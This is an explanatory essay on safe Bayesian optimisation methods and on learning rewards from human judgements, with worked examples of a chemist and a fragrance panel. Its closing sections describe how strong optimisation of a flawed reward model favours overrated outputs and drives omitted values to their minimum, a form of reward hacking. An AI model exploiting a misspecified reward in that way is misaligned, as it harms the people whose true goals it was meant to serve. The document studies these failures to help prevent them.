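1. It fits a Gaussian process to the measured margins and computes a confidence band, μ(x) ± βσ(x), which should contain the true margin at every temperature.
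2. It takes the lower edge of the band at each temperature in the safe set and subtracts L times the distance to another temperature. If the result is at least zero, that other temperature joins the safe set.
3. Within the safe set, it marks the temperatures that could still give the best yield, and those where a good reading would allow the set to grow.
4. It runs the marked temperature about which it is most uncertain, then returns to step 1.

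If the band and L are both valid, every temperature in the safe set really is safe.

Suppose the chemist switches to an older vessel and measures a margin of 10 units at 60 °C, without noise. She believes the margin changes by at most 0.5 units per degree. At that rate, it would take a change of at least 20 degrees to use up the margin, so the algorithm treats everything from 40 to 80 °C as safe. In fact, the margin shrinks by 1 unit for every degree of heating, and anything above 70 °C is unsafe. The algorithm's first experiment away from 60 °C is at 40 or 80 °C, the ends of the range, where the uncertainty is greatest. At 80 °C, the pressure exceeds the limit by 10 units.

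Starting at the cool end would not protect her. A run at 40 °C gives a margin of 30 units, which should last for 60 degrees if it shrinks by at most 0.5 units per degree, so SafeOpt extends the safe set to 100 °C. The two readings already show the margin changing twice as fast as she said it could, but SafeOpt doesn't check L against the data. A user could easily add this check, though it would catch only some errors. Two readings show how steep the curve must be at some point between them, but it could still be steeper elsewhere, however many readings she takes.

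### What the RKHS norm measures

The width of the confidence band depends on β. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use a value with a proven guarantee:

β = B + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ)).

Here R measures the size of the noise, δ is the accepted probability that the band fails, and K, λ and I are the same as in the formulas for the posterior. The user must supply B, an upper bound on the margin curve's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the collection of curves that a given kernel can build. Without noise, β equals B.

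The RKHS norm is a single number that measures how large and how wiggly a curve is by the standards of the kernel. It is the complexity that Bogunovic and Krause limited in their regret bound. To compute it, write the curve as a sum of copies of the kernel, centred at points xᵢ with positive or negative weights aᵢ. The norm is then

√(Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)).

With a kernel of height 1, a single bump of height 10 has a norm of 10. A curve that changes quickly has a larger norm because it needs large copies of the kernel with opposite signs that partly cancel. If the length-scale is 15 °C, a curve that falls from +10 to −10 has a norm of at least 15 if it falls within 30 degrees, and at least 61 if it falls within 5 degrees.

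The number also depends on the kernel. A fall from +10 to −10 within 15 °C requires a norm of at least 23 with a length-scale of 15 °C, but at least 41 with a length-scale of 30 °C. The chemist may have a good sense of how pressure responds to heat and still not know what to enter for B.

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that gives an upper bound from realistic prior knowledge. Some give lower bounds from values of the function, but safety requires an upper bound. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a follow-up for control engineers, says it is currently impossible to bound the norm reliably from established engineering knowledge.

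The norm also covers the whole curve, including the part beyond the safety limit. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a fixed number at every step. The state settles down if the number is 0.9999 but grows exponentially if it is 1.0001. A safety curve may therefore be steepest in the region the search must avoid.

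Some popular variants of SafeOpt don't use L at all and count an option as safe if the lower edge of the band is at least zero. With a prior mean of zero, a length-scale of 15 °C and the reading of 10 units at 60 °C, the safe set then depends on B:

| Assumed bound on the norm | Highest temperature counted as safe |
|---|---|
| 10 | 72.5 °C |
| 20 | 67.1 °C |
| 50 | 63.0 °C |

The true limit is 70 °C. Any curve that falls from 10 to 0 between 60 and 70 °C has a norm of at least 16.7, so a bound of 10 is too low and admits unsafe temperatures. A bound of 50 keeps her within the limit but allows a first step of only three degrees.

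### A shortcut, a bound too low and a bound too high

As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt replaced the proven value of β with a rule of thumb, typically a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. Safety requires the confidence band to contain the function at every option throughout the search. With a factor of 2, the band extends two standard deviations either side of the mean, which covers about 95% of a normal distribution. But that figure applies to one option at a time, and only if the Gaussian process describes the function correctly.

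They tested the shortcut on 100 randomly generated functions of one variable, all with a norm of 10. Each search had 20 trials, and they repeated it 10,000 times per function with fresh noise. On one function, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs broke the safety limit. That function was the worst of the 100, and the average was much lower. They also ran SafeOpt with the proven formula for β and different values of B, setting δ to 1%:

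| Setting | Runs that broke the limit, average | Runs that broke the limit, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm bound 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

Final performance is the value of the option the model ranks highest, as a share of the distance from the safety limit to the true maximum.

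The theorem guarantees a failure rate of at most 1%, the level the user accepted, for each function separately. With the norm bound set too low, the average failure rate was 0.86%, but on the worst function 1,338 of 10,000 runs failed. The chemist has only one reaction, and she can't tell in advance whether it resembles the average function or the worst one.

Too much caution can also stop the algorithm from exploring. With a bound of 20, more than two thirds of runs never got started, because the band was so wide that the algorithm couldn't certify any new option as safe. Even the correct bound kept 30% of runs from starting. A user who judges settings by their results would probably prefer the fixed factor of 2, which finished with better options and broke no limit in 96% of runs. The user can't adjust β by trial and error, because each trial would have to be safe.

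A wrong kernel can do as much damage as a wrong norm bound. In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) gave SafeOpt a length-scale three times too long and the norm bound that would have been right for the correct kernel. For a substantial part of the 50-trial search, more than 30% of the trials so far had broken the safety limit, although the target was zero violations. When an overstated length-scale hid the peak at 95 °C, the chemist lost only yield, but the same mistake in a safety model can cause an accident.

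### A steepness bound that engineers can judge

Fiedler and colleagues propose to leave the norm out of the safety calculation. Their algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), relies on the steepness bound L and a bound E on the size of the measurement error. After a reading y at one temperature, it counts another temperature as safe if

y − E − L × (distance between the two) ≥ 0.

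The algorithm still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe option to try next, but not to determine which options are safe. A bad kernel can therefore slow the search without making it dangerous, and users can tune β freely. If L and E are correct and the starting set is safe, every trial is safe with certainty. If L and E are both 1, the chemist's reading of 10 units at 60 °C would allow her to go up to 69 °C.

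In tests on the same kind of functions, LoSBO never broke the limit, failed to get started in only 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.9%. But the researchers calculated each function's steepness from the function itself and added 10%, so these tests show how LoSBO performs when the expert is right. If the chemist enters 0.5 for L when the true value is 1, LoSBO counts temperatures up to 78 °C as safe.

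The case for LoSBO is that she is less likely to make this mistake. A limit on how fast pressure rises with temperature is something that she can discuss with colleagues and check against a textbook, and the 2025 follow-up by Fiedler and colleagues suggests deriving such limits from physics or detailed simulations. Too much caution is also cheaper here. If she sets L at 2 and there is no noise, her runs towards the limit go to 65, 67.5 and 68.75 °C, each covering half the remaining distance. (If her heater moves only in steps of 5 degrees, however, she gets stuck at 65.)

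Tokmak and colleagues object that a steepness bound L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. They have a point, because L must also hold in places that nobody has tested, and almost any value would fail for their runaway system. Still, a chemist who worries about a runaway reaction can raise L or narrow the range, while it is much less clear how she should change her figure for the norm.

*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) describes using a LoSBO variant to tune a controller on a real Opel Astra. The engineers adjusted one controller setting first and then three together, choosing the steepness bounds from expert knowledge and simulation. One of the two bounds was 4 in the first experiment and 10 in the second. In one run, the search broke no safety limit and found a setting about 28% better than the safe one it started from.

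In the car tests, some data points were also transmitted incorrectly, which distorted the optimisation. LoSBO's proof requires that no reading is wrong by more than E, and an engineer who sets E from the sensor's ordinary noise does not account for corrupted transmissions.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, keep the norm but estimate it during the search. The norm of the model's own mean curve is easy to compute, but it usually approaches the true norm from below, and underestimating the norm is dangerous. Their algorithm therefore generates many random curves that fit the readings so far and calculates the norm of each. It requires B to be at least the average of these norms plus an allowance for sampling error. A neural network trained on artificial functions with known norms provides the initial estimate.

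The estimate gets closer to the true norm as readings accumulate. In an illustration with a true norm of 1, the algorithm required B to be at least 5.71 after 5 readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. In another test, the true norm was 2 and SafeOpt received a bound of 0.4, which led it to try unsafe options. PACSBO began with similarly optimistic settings but raised its estimate early enough to stay safe.

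PACSBO came with a guarantee for its norm estimate but no proof that the search was safe. Its 2025 successor, by Tokmak and colleagues, adds this proof. With the settings in their experiments, it gives 99% confidence that the probability of a completely safe search is at least 89%, which would still allow about one search in nine to break the limit. In practice, the estimate fell below the true norm for only 2 of 200 test functions. On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt broke the limit with a bound of 1 and missed the optimum with a bound of 25. The new method found the optimum and stayed safe.

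The user must still supply a kernel and a safe starting set for both versions, which also depend on how the random curves are generated. PACSBO assumes that these curves have norms at least as large, on average, as that of the real function. The successor assumes that the real norm behaves like one more draw from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior on the function. If the chemist's readings between 55 and 65 °C show a gentle decline, the chemist can't tell from them that the margin collapses at 75 °C. The estimate allows for such a collapse only if the random curves include ones that steep.

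Both methods have controlled a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motorised arm must keep balanced upright. PACSBO tuned two controller settings over 15 trials without a failure, and its successor did the same over 30. These experiments show that the methods work on a physical machine, but two searches provide little evidence of how often a search would fail. A method that broke the limit in 30% of searches would still complete two without a failure about half the time.

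### Accepting some unsafe trials

Zhang and colleagues drop the assumptions about the safety curve, but the user must accept some unsafe trials. Their method, SAFE-BOCP, uses conformal prediction, a family of techniques that adjust a model's error bars according to how often they have been wrong. The user sets the largest acceptable share of unsafe trials, and the algorithm keeps a running score that rises after each unsafe trial and falls slightly after each safe one. A higher score widens the confidence band. Once the score reaches 1, the band becomes infinitely wide and the algorithm may only repeat options from the starting set.

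Suppose the chemist has 25 runs and accepts a rate of 20%, or five unsafe runs. If the score starts at zero and the update rate is 2, the value in most of the researchers' tests, an unsafe run adds 1.71 and a safe run subtracts 0.29. After a first unsafe run, she must make three runs in the starting set. After enough safe runs, the score falls to zero and the band has no width, so the algorithm will try anything that the model's best estimate puts within the limit. It keeps to the budget of unsafe runs without identifying which conditions are unsafe.

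In simulations, SAFE-BOCP stayed within the chosen rate of unsafe trials even with the wrong length-scale. One test used film recommendations and counted a film as "unsafe" if the user rated it below 4 out of 5. Limiting the rate is sensible there because a few dull films do little harm, but for a pressure vessel even one failure is too many. The method also ignores the severity of each failure, so exceeding the limit by 1 unit affects the score as much as exceeding it by 30.

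Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for any rate above zero, but their proof works only if the budget allows at least one unsafe trial. No other method could avoid this, because if the chemist assumes nothing about how the margin changes, any first step beyond the starting set could break the limit.

### A safe start and a warning sign

Even SAFE-BOCP needs a starting option that is truly safe, and all these methods depend on the expert to identify one for the first trial. The chemist can rely on earlier runs at 60 °C if the older vessel has not weakened since. A doctor has weaker evidence, because a setting that was safe for previous patients may not be safe for the next one.

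The methods also need a measurement that gets worse gradually as danger approaches, except for SAFE-BOCP, which only needs to know whether each trial was safe. Pressure works well for this, but it gives no warning of a toxic by-product. In *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement*, an algorithm adjusted the strength of brain stimulation in six rats while they performed a task, using their reaction times to measure success. In every rat, it settled on a strength close to the one that a systematic sweep had found. Reaction times can show whether stimulation is helping, but they may not show how close an animal is to a seizure. If the only safety reading is whether a seizure has occurred, every safe trial gives the same reading, so SafeOpt and LoSBO have no shrinking margin from which to judge the next step.

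## When human judgement defines the goal

A pressure reading or a measured yield can show that the chemist is wrong. If someone runs the reaction at 95 °C and gets a 90% yield, that result is evidence against her belief in 60 °C, whether or not she accepts it, so her goal is a measured goal. Suppose instead that the reaction makes a fragrance, and the aim is the scent that customers will like best. The firm asks a panel to compare samples, fits a model to the answers, and uses an algorithm to search for the sample with the highest score. The fitted model is called a reward model because it learns what people want from their judgements and is then used as the objective. This is a judged goal, because the panel's answers are the only evidence about it.

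The firm wants a scent that people still like after a month, but panellists who smell twenty samples in a row may favour the strong ones. The panel can be wrong only because the firm has this further goal. If the firm wanted only to please these panellists that afternoon, their answers would be right by definition. A company that trains a language model is in the same position. It wants true and useful answers, but a rater's click shows only which answer looked better to that rater.

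The weak form of the assumption about experts relies on data to correct their errors. When human judgement defines the goal, the data are those judgements. If all the raters share a bias, collecting more of their judgements will not correct it.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used comparisons to train programs that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. They gave contractors a task description of one or two sentences. The contractors then watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and usually picked the better clip within three to five seconds. Three processes ran side by side:

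1. The program acted so as to maximise the reward that the current reward model predicted.
2. The software chose pairs of clips from this behaviour and sent them to a person to compare.
3. The software refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

Fifteen minutes to five hours of human time was enough for most of the tasks. The researchers could check this because each game or simulator had its own score, which they hid from the program. New behaviours, such as a backflip, had no score, so the researchers could only judge the videos by eye.

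To turn choices into rewards, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952. If A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, it assumes that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the observed answers most probable. Huang and colleagues used the same formula, but their search gradually replaced the expert's answers with measured results, which a reward model does not have.

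Suppose A is the better of two answers, but raters prefer B 70% of the time. The formula then gives B a lead of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and more data only makes the model surer of it:

| Comparisons | Choices of the worse answer | Estimated lead of the worse answer | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 0.85 | −0.1 to 1.8 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.85 | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 7,000 | 0.85 | 0.8 to 0.9 |

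After 20 comparisons, the range still includes zero, so a cautious user would not yet rank the two answers. After 10,000, even that user would have no statistical reason to doubt that B is better, although it is not.

Careless mistakes do less damage because they shrink A's lead without reversing it. A rater who knows that A is better but answers at random half the time will still pick A in 75% of comparisons, which gives A a lead of 1.10. Christiano and colleagues allowed for carelessness by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. When raters are biased, this assumption makes the error slightly worse, because the model treats some of the votes for A as accidents and raises B's false lead from 0.85 to 0.96.

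The formula also does not distinguish inconsistent raters from raters who disagree with each other. The data and B's lead of 0.85 are the same whether every rater picks B seven times in ten or 70% of raters always pick B and 30% always pick A. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long, and points out that some tasks may have no single correct preference. A program that maximises the pooled reward would give both users the detailed answer.

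### One behaviour, many possible goals

When the goal is measured, the results can show that an expert is usually wrong, and the algorithm can then reverse her answers. Could an algorithm detect and correct raters' bias from their judgements alone?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an algorithm can't infer an irrational person's preferences from her behaviour without further assumptions. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers the reward a person is pursuing from what she does. They describe the person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns that reward into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. The algorithm's only input is the behaviour, p(R). To make its task as easy as possible, they assume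 this input specifies exactly what she would do in every situation.

Suppose the chemist, under no instructions about yield, always runs her reaction at 60 °C. At least four descriptions fit:

- She wants a high yield and has a false belief about where it lies.
- She wants runs at 60 °C for their own sake, and plans perfectly.
- She wants nothing in particular, and her planner produces runs at 60 °C whatever the reward.
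- She wants a low yield, and her planner treats every reward as its opposite.

Further observation cannot separate these explanations, because they all predict the same behaviour everywhere. More generally, the theorem shows that for any reward function, some planner would produce the observed behaviour. Whatever the algorithm then does on her behalf, she might have a reward function for which it falls short by at least half of the worst possible amount. If two options can each be worth anything from −1 to 1, the worst possible shortfall is 2, and even an algorithm that chooses by tossing a coin can fall short by 1 on average.

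Armstrong and Mindermann show that this impossibility result holds even when the algorithm favours simple explanations, which usually removes results of this kind. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that describes both. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. The description in which she wants nothing contains that information and hardly anything else, so it is among the simplest. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few characters to the program, so "she wants a high yield" and "she wants a low yield" are about equally simple, and the algorithm can't use simplicity to choose between them.

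The proof requires a programming language that can express operations like negation briefly, as any ordinary language can. The further claim that a sensible description of a person is more complex than the silly ones is a conjecture. The argument for it is that a sensible description needs a lot of detail. Anchoring, for instance, seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of the planner would have to include the size of that difference. The result about opposite goals doesn't depend on this conjecture.

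People do often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour alone, which the paper calls normative assumptions. Asking the chemist about her goal still requires such assumptions, since anyone who believes her answer assumes that she is honest and knows what she wants. The Bradley–Terry model also includes a normative assumption, that people choose the better option more often than not. This assumption determines which of two opposite rewards the model infers, and it is false in the 70% example.

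### How accurate the model of the person must be

A false assumption about people would matter less if small errors in it caused only small errors in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless under three common assumptions. Optimality means the person always takes a best action. Boltzmann rationality means she takes better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is an action's long-run value and β measures how reliably she chooses better actions. (With two options, immediate rewards and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.) Maximal causal entropy means she balances gaining reward against keeping her behaviour random.

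They used two standards of success. The looser one requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation. The stricter one requires the learned reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward.

| Assumed behaviour | Harmless errors if the best policies must match | Harmless errors if the whole ranking must match |
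|---|---|---|
| Optimality | none | no guarantee even without errors |
| Boltzmann rationality | any, if she takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | a wrong β |
| Maximal causal entropy | some, with no simple description | a wrong weight on randomness |

The looser standard is somewhat reassuring for users of the Boltzmann model, because it allows the person to make many kinds of mistake, in any pattern, as long as she chooses the best action more often than any other. Raters who prefer the worse answer 70% of the time do not meet that condition.

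None of the three models tolerates a wrong picture of how actions lead to outcomes or a wrong discount factor, the number between 0 and 1 by which the person multiplies a reward's value for each step she has to wait for it. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that even a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a similar reward, although Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that it would give one. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank policies identically, to 1. However small the error in the discount factor, the distance can be as large as 0.5, at which point the two rewards have almost nothing in common.

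A hypothetical loan shows how a small error in an assumed discount factor can lead a machine to the wrong choice. A person with a discount factor of 0.95 is indifferent to a loan that pays her 950 units now and costs her 1,000 at the next step. An algorithm that assumes a factor of 0.96 could infer from her indifference that the loan pays 960 and costs 1,000. A machine that maximises this inferred reward with her real factor of 0.95 would value the loan at 10 units and choose it over an option she values at 9. An assumed factor of 0.951 would have the same effect if the amounts borrowed and repaid were ten times as large.

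The danger may be smaller in practice, because the example depends on enormous rewards that almost cancel, and few people's goals include any. Skalse and Abate suggest excluding such rewards in advance, though whoever does so must be sure that this doesn't exclude the person's true reward. Their theorems establish what an algorithm can't guarantee, not how often it will go wrong.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) were more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also began with a negative result. They showed that for any set of recorded actions that vary continuously, such as amounts of engine thrust, there is a possible human whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model, and for whom every recorded action was the most likely one, but whose true reward is very far from the one the algorithm infers. They constructed this human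 by changing the behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, a coincidence they consider unlikely in practice.

Their good news requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never turn her towards vanilla. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most

(2/c) × D,

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the assumed model, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the human model therefore halves the bound. This helps with slight errors. Raters who reverse a 70% preference depart a long way from the model, so the bound allows a large error in the reward.

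Hong and colleagues then simulated people who overestimated their control over a grid world, where moves went astray 30% of the time, and people who overvalued nearby rewards. In both cases, when the algorithm's model of the person was slightly wrong, the inferred reward was slightly wrong too. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players and gradually shifted the algorithm's model of the player from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The inferred reward became more accurate as the model improved.

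These tests had only one unknown number each, such as the position of the landing pad, and real goals are far more complicated. Skalse and Abate raise three objections to the theory. It assumes that a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. It leaves open when log-concavity holds, and Hong and colleagues themselves found a simple navigation problem where it does not. Finally, it measures error by the numerical distance between rewards. A lead of 0.01 for A is numerically close to a lead of 0.01 for B, but a machine that picks the higher reward will choose A in one case and B in the other.

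The two results are compatible, because one concerns the worst case and the other biases that people plausibly have. Better models of human error will probably give better rewards most of the time. But nobody can tell from the judgements whether a particular model is good enough. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their bound when its conditions fail could make a catastrophic inference without knowing it.

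### Options that the person never considered

A choice reveals a preference only among the options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught her eye. She never noticed the cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. Similarly, if the chemist only considered temperatures between 40 and 80 °C, an algorithm that assumes she also considered 95 °C will infer that she dislikes something about 95 °C.

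In simulations of this mistake on four small maps, a person demonstrated the best route she had considered, and a robot inferred from it how much she disliked lava and long walks. The robot's list of the routes she had considered was wrong in various ways. In the typical case, the robot still chose an equally good route, so the error caused no loss. The severe failures came when the best route was missing from the person's list and each list contained routes that the other lacked. The mean loss in these cases was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7, compared with a mean of 0.23 for the next worst kind of error. In one such case, the person had considered only two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list included shorter routes with less lava, so it inferred that she had rejected them because she wanted lava and long walks.

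Freedman and colleagues also prove that the average loss is zero when errors in either direction are equally likely and the person would choose the same route from either list. The helpful errors then offset the harmful ones. Real oversights are rarely so balanced. In their simulation of a person who considers only routes that end at the goal, the robot lost 0.67.

One recommendation is to assume that the person considered many options, because this makes the severe failures less likely. This can't be a general rule, though, because the robot in the peanut example went wrong by assuming that the person had considered more options than they had.

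Comparisons avoid part of this problem because the rater sees both options. But a rater may skim two long answers and miss an error near the end of one. The reward model then receives the full answers with a preference based only on what the rater noticed.

### What raters of language models get wrong

Companies train language models with the same loop, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using written answers instead of clips. The contractors in 2017 had to recognise good play in a two-second clip, whereas raters of language models may have to judge a long answer on a subject they don't know. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, longer answers tend to look more helpful, and raters may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a correct one. In a 2023 survey cited by the textbook, Casper and colleagues warned that feedback can contain annotators' biases, inconsistent instructions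 and unresolved disagreements about values.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of research on surveys and judgement, which has found that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, make up preferences on the spot, and understand the same question differently. The researchers looked for raters in two RLHF data sets whose answers were highly inconsistent. Removing these raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

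If the inconsistent raters had only been careless, their errors would have had no particular direction, and removing them should have changed the averages much less. The shift is therefore good evidence that they leaned one way, as Ghafouri and colleagues report. It is weaker evidence that the remaining labels are right, because a rater can be consistent but biased, and someone who gives different answers to a hard question may have real doubts.

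Raters' working conditions may be one source of shared bias, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). Most raters are paid annotators, often on contract, who work inside managed production systems. If those conditions shift many raters' judgements in the same direction, the reward model can learn that shift even when each rater answers independently. The paper presents this as a plausible hypothesis, proposes a framework for testing it, and doesn't claim to have measured the effect.

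*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that superficial features, such as wordiness, were unevenly distributed between the answers that people chose and those they rejected in the training data of widely used reward models. A reward model can therefore predict human choices partly from these features, and it may continue to reward them where they add nothing. Retraining reward models on counterfactual examples intended to break this link cut average miscalibration by 6.9% and the average absolute difference in skew by 10.6%, a partial improvement. The fix also relied on a value judgement that wordiness is a fault rather than something people want.

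### Bringing in other evidence

One response is to model human error in more detail. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review attempts to replace the usual assumptions about patience and risk with ones closer to what psychologists observe. The benefit can be large. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality damaged the inferred reward far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one of their examples, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't see a bigger one further away. An algorithm that assumes she plans ahead wrongly infers that the far reward can't be much better than the near one, while an algorithm that models her short-sightedness avoids this mistake.

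Somebody still has to find out which bias a person has. Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data in one step and their rewards in another but, according to Skalse and Abate, met serious practical difficulties. Learning both at once from the same behaviour is subject to the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

A designer could also have the algorithm estimate its uncertainty about the reward. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on random resamples of the comparisons and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. They call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it made performance worse. Disagreement between the models can reveal where comparisons are scarce, but not a bias that all the models share. With the 10,000 comparisons in the 70% example, nearly every model would give the worse answer a lead of between 0.8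 and 0.9, so the estimated uncertainty would be low.

The uncertainty is useful here only if it covers the raters as well as the reward. Suppose the designer gives a 20% probability to raters having their preference backwards on this type of question, and has no prior view about whether answer A or B is better. After 10,000 comparisons that mostly favour B, the probability that the raters have it backwards is still 20%, because the data fit equally well whether B is better and they are right, or A is better and they are wrong. The algorithm would then be 80% sure that B is better instead of almost certain, and could avoid choices that would be very harmful if A were better. But the 20% is the designer's estimate, and more comparisons will not improve it.

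Skalse and Abate suggest combining different sources of data, as some researchers have done with demonstrations and comparisons. This works best when the sources have different faults. For example, people might prefer the longer of two answers in a comparison but write a short one when asked for an example. The conflict would reveal a problem, though it wouldn't show which kind of evidence to believe.

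Checks against facts go further, because they turn part of a judged goal into a measured one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends addressing fluent wrong answers with fact-checking, expert labels and answers tied to retrieved documents. How designers use the checks matters as much as their number. Suppose they verify 100 of the comparisons in the 70% example and find that A is better each time. If they add these to the 10,000 biased answers as ordinary data, the false lead falls only from 0.85 to 0.81, and they would need more than 4,000 verified comparisons to reverse it. If they keep the 100 separate and compare them with the raters' choices, they will find that the raters were right only about 30 times, which is enough to reveal the bias, much as Cooke's seed questions reveal an overconfident expert.

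An expert's label is a weaker check than a fact, since it is another judgement and experts in one field can share a mistake. Facts can show whether a date or a calculation is correct, but not whether an answer is tactful or a summary treats each side of a dispute fairly. On such questions, a bias that the raters share stays in the reward model.

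## What strong optimisation does with a wrong goal

A slightly wrong reward model can still be useful. If the fragrance firm scores ten recipes and makes the one with the highest score, it will probably get a decent scent. But suppose one possible recipe in a thousand turns sour within an hour, and the reward model happens to score these recipes above all the good ones. The firm's chance of picking a sour scent then depends on how many recipes it searches:

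| Recipes searched | Chance that the top-scoring recipe turns sour |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The reward model is equally accurate in every row. A high score can mean that a recipe is good or that the model overrates it, and a longer search is more likely to find overrated recipes. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops working once people make it a target.

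Ordinary noise does much less damage. Suppose the score is the scent's true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that expected true quality then rises in proportion to the score. If quality has a standard deviation of 2 points and the error has one of 1 point, the proportion is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. A recipe that scores 3 points above average will be about 2.4 points better, so a longer search still finds better scents. True quality can fall only if the errors are of another kind, such as a few very large ones or the omission of something important from the score.

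### Goals that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a goal whose only fault is incompleteness. A person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the goal she gives a machine includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so eventually the machine can raise one only by lowering another. The machine keeps changing the world until its score is as high as possible.

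Their first theorem shows that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the machine could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute that counts towards the score.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designer puts only those two in the goal. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two at 7, and nothing can fall below zero:

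| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Machine's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimising the incomplete goal works well at first, because the system most lacks revenue and engagement. Past the middle of the table, further optimisation does harm, and gaining the last 0.14 points of score lowers true value by 1.86 points.

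The loss stays small here only because the attributes can't go below zero. The second theorem covers cases where they can fall much further. It requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete goal eventually drives the true value below any given level, whatever the search algorithm, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

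The argument depends on the shared resources, because if raising revenue never reduced the community's well-being, leaving well-being out of the goal would be harmless. The theorems describe the end result of unlimited optimisation, and a real system may stop long before that. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, among other works, for the idea of deliberately limiting optimisation.

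Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that three remedies work within their model. In one, the machine leaves every attribute omitted from its goal exactly as it was, so any rise in its score is a real gain. They admit this is hard to do, because it means protecting a large set of things that nobody has listed.

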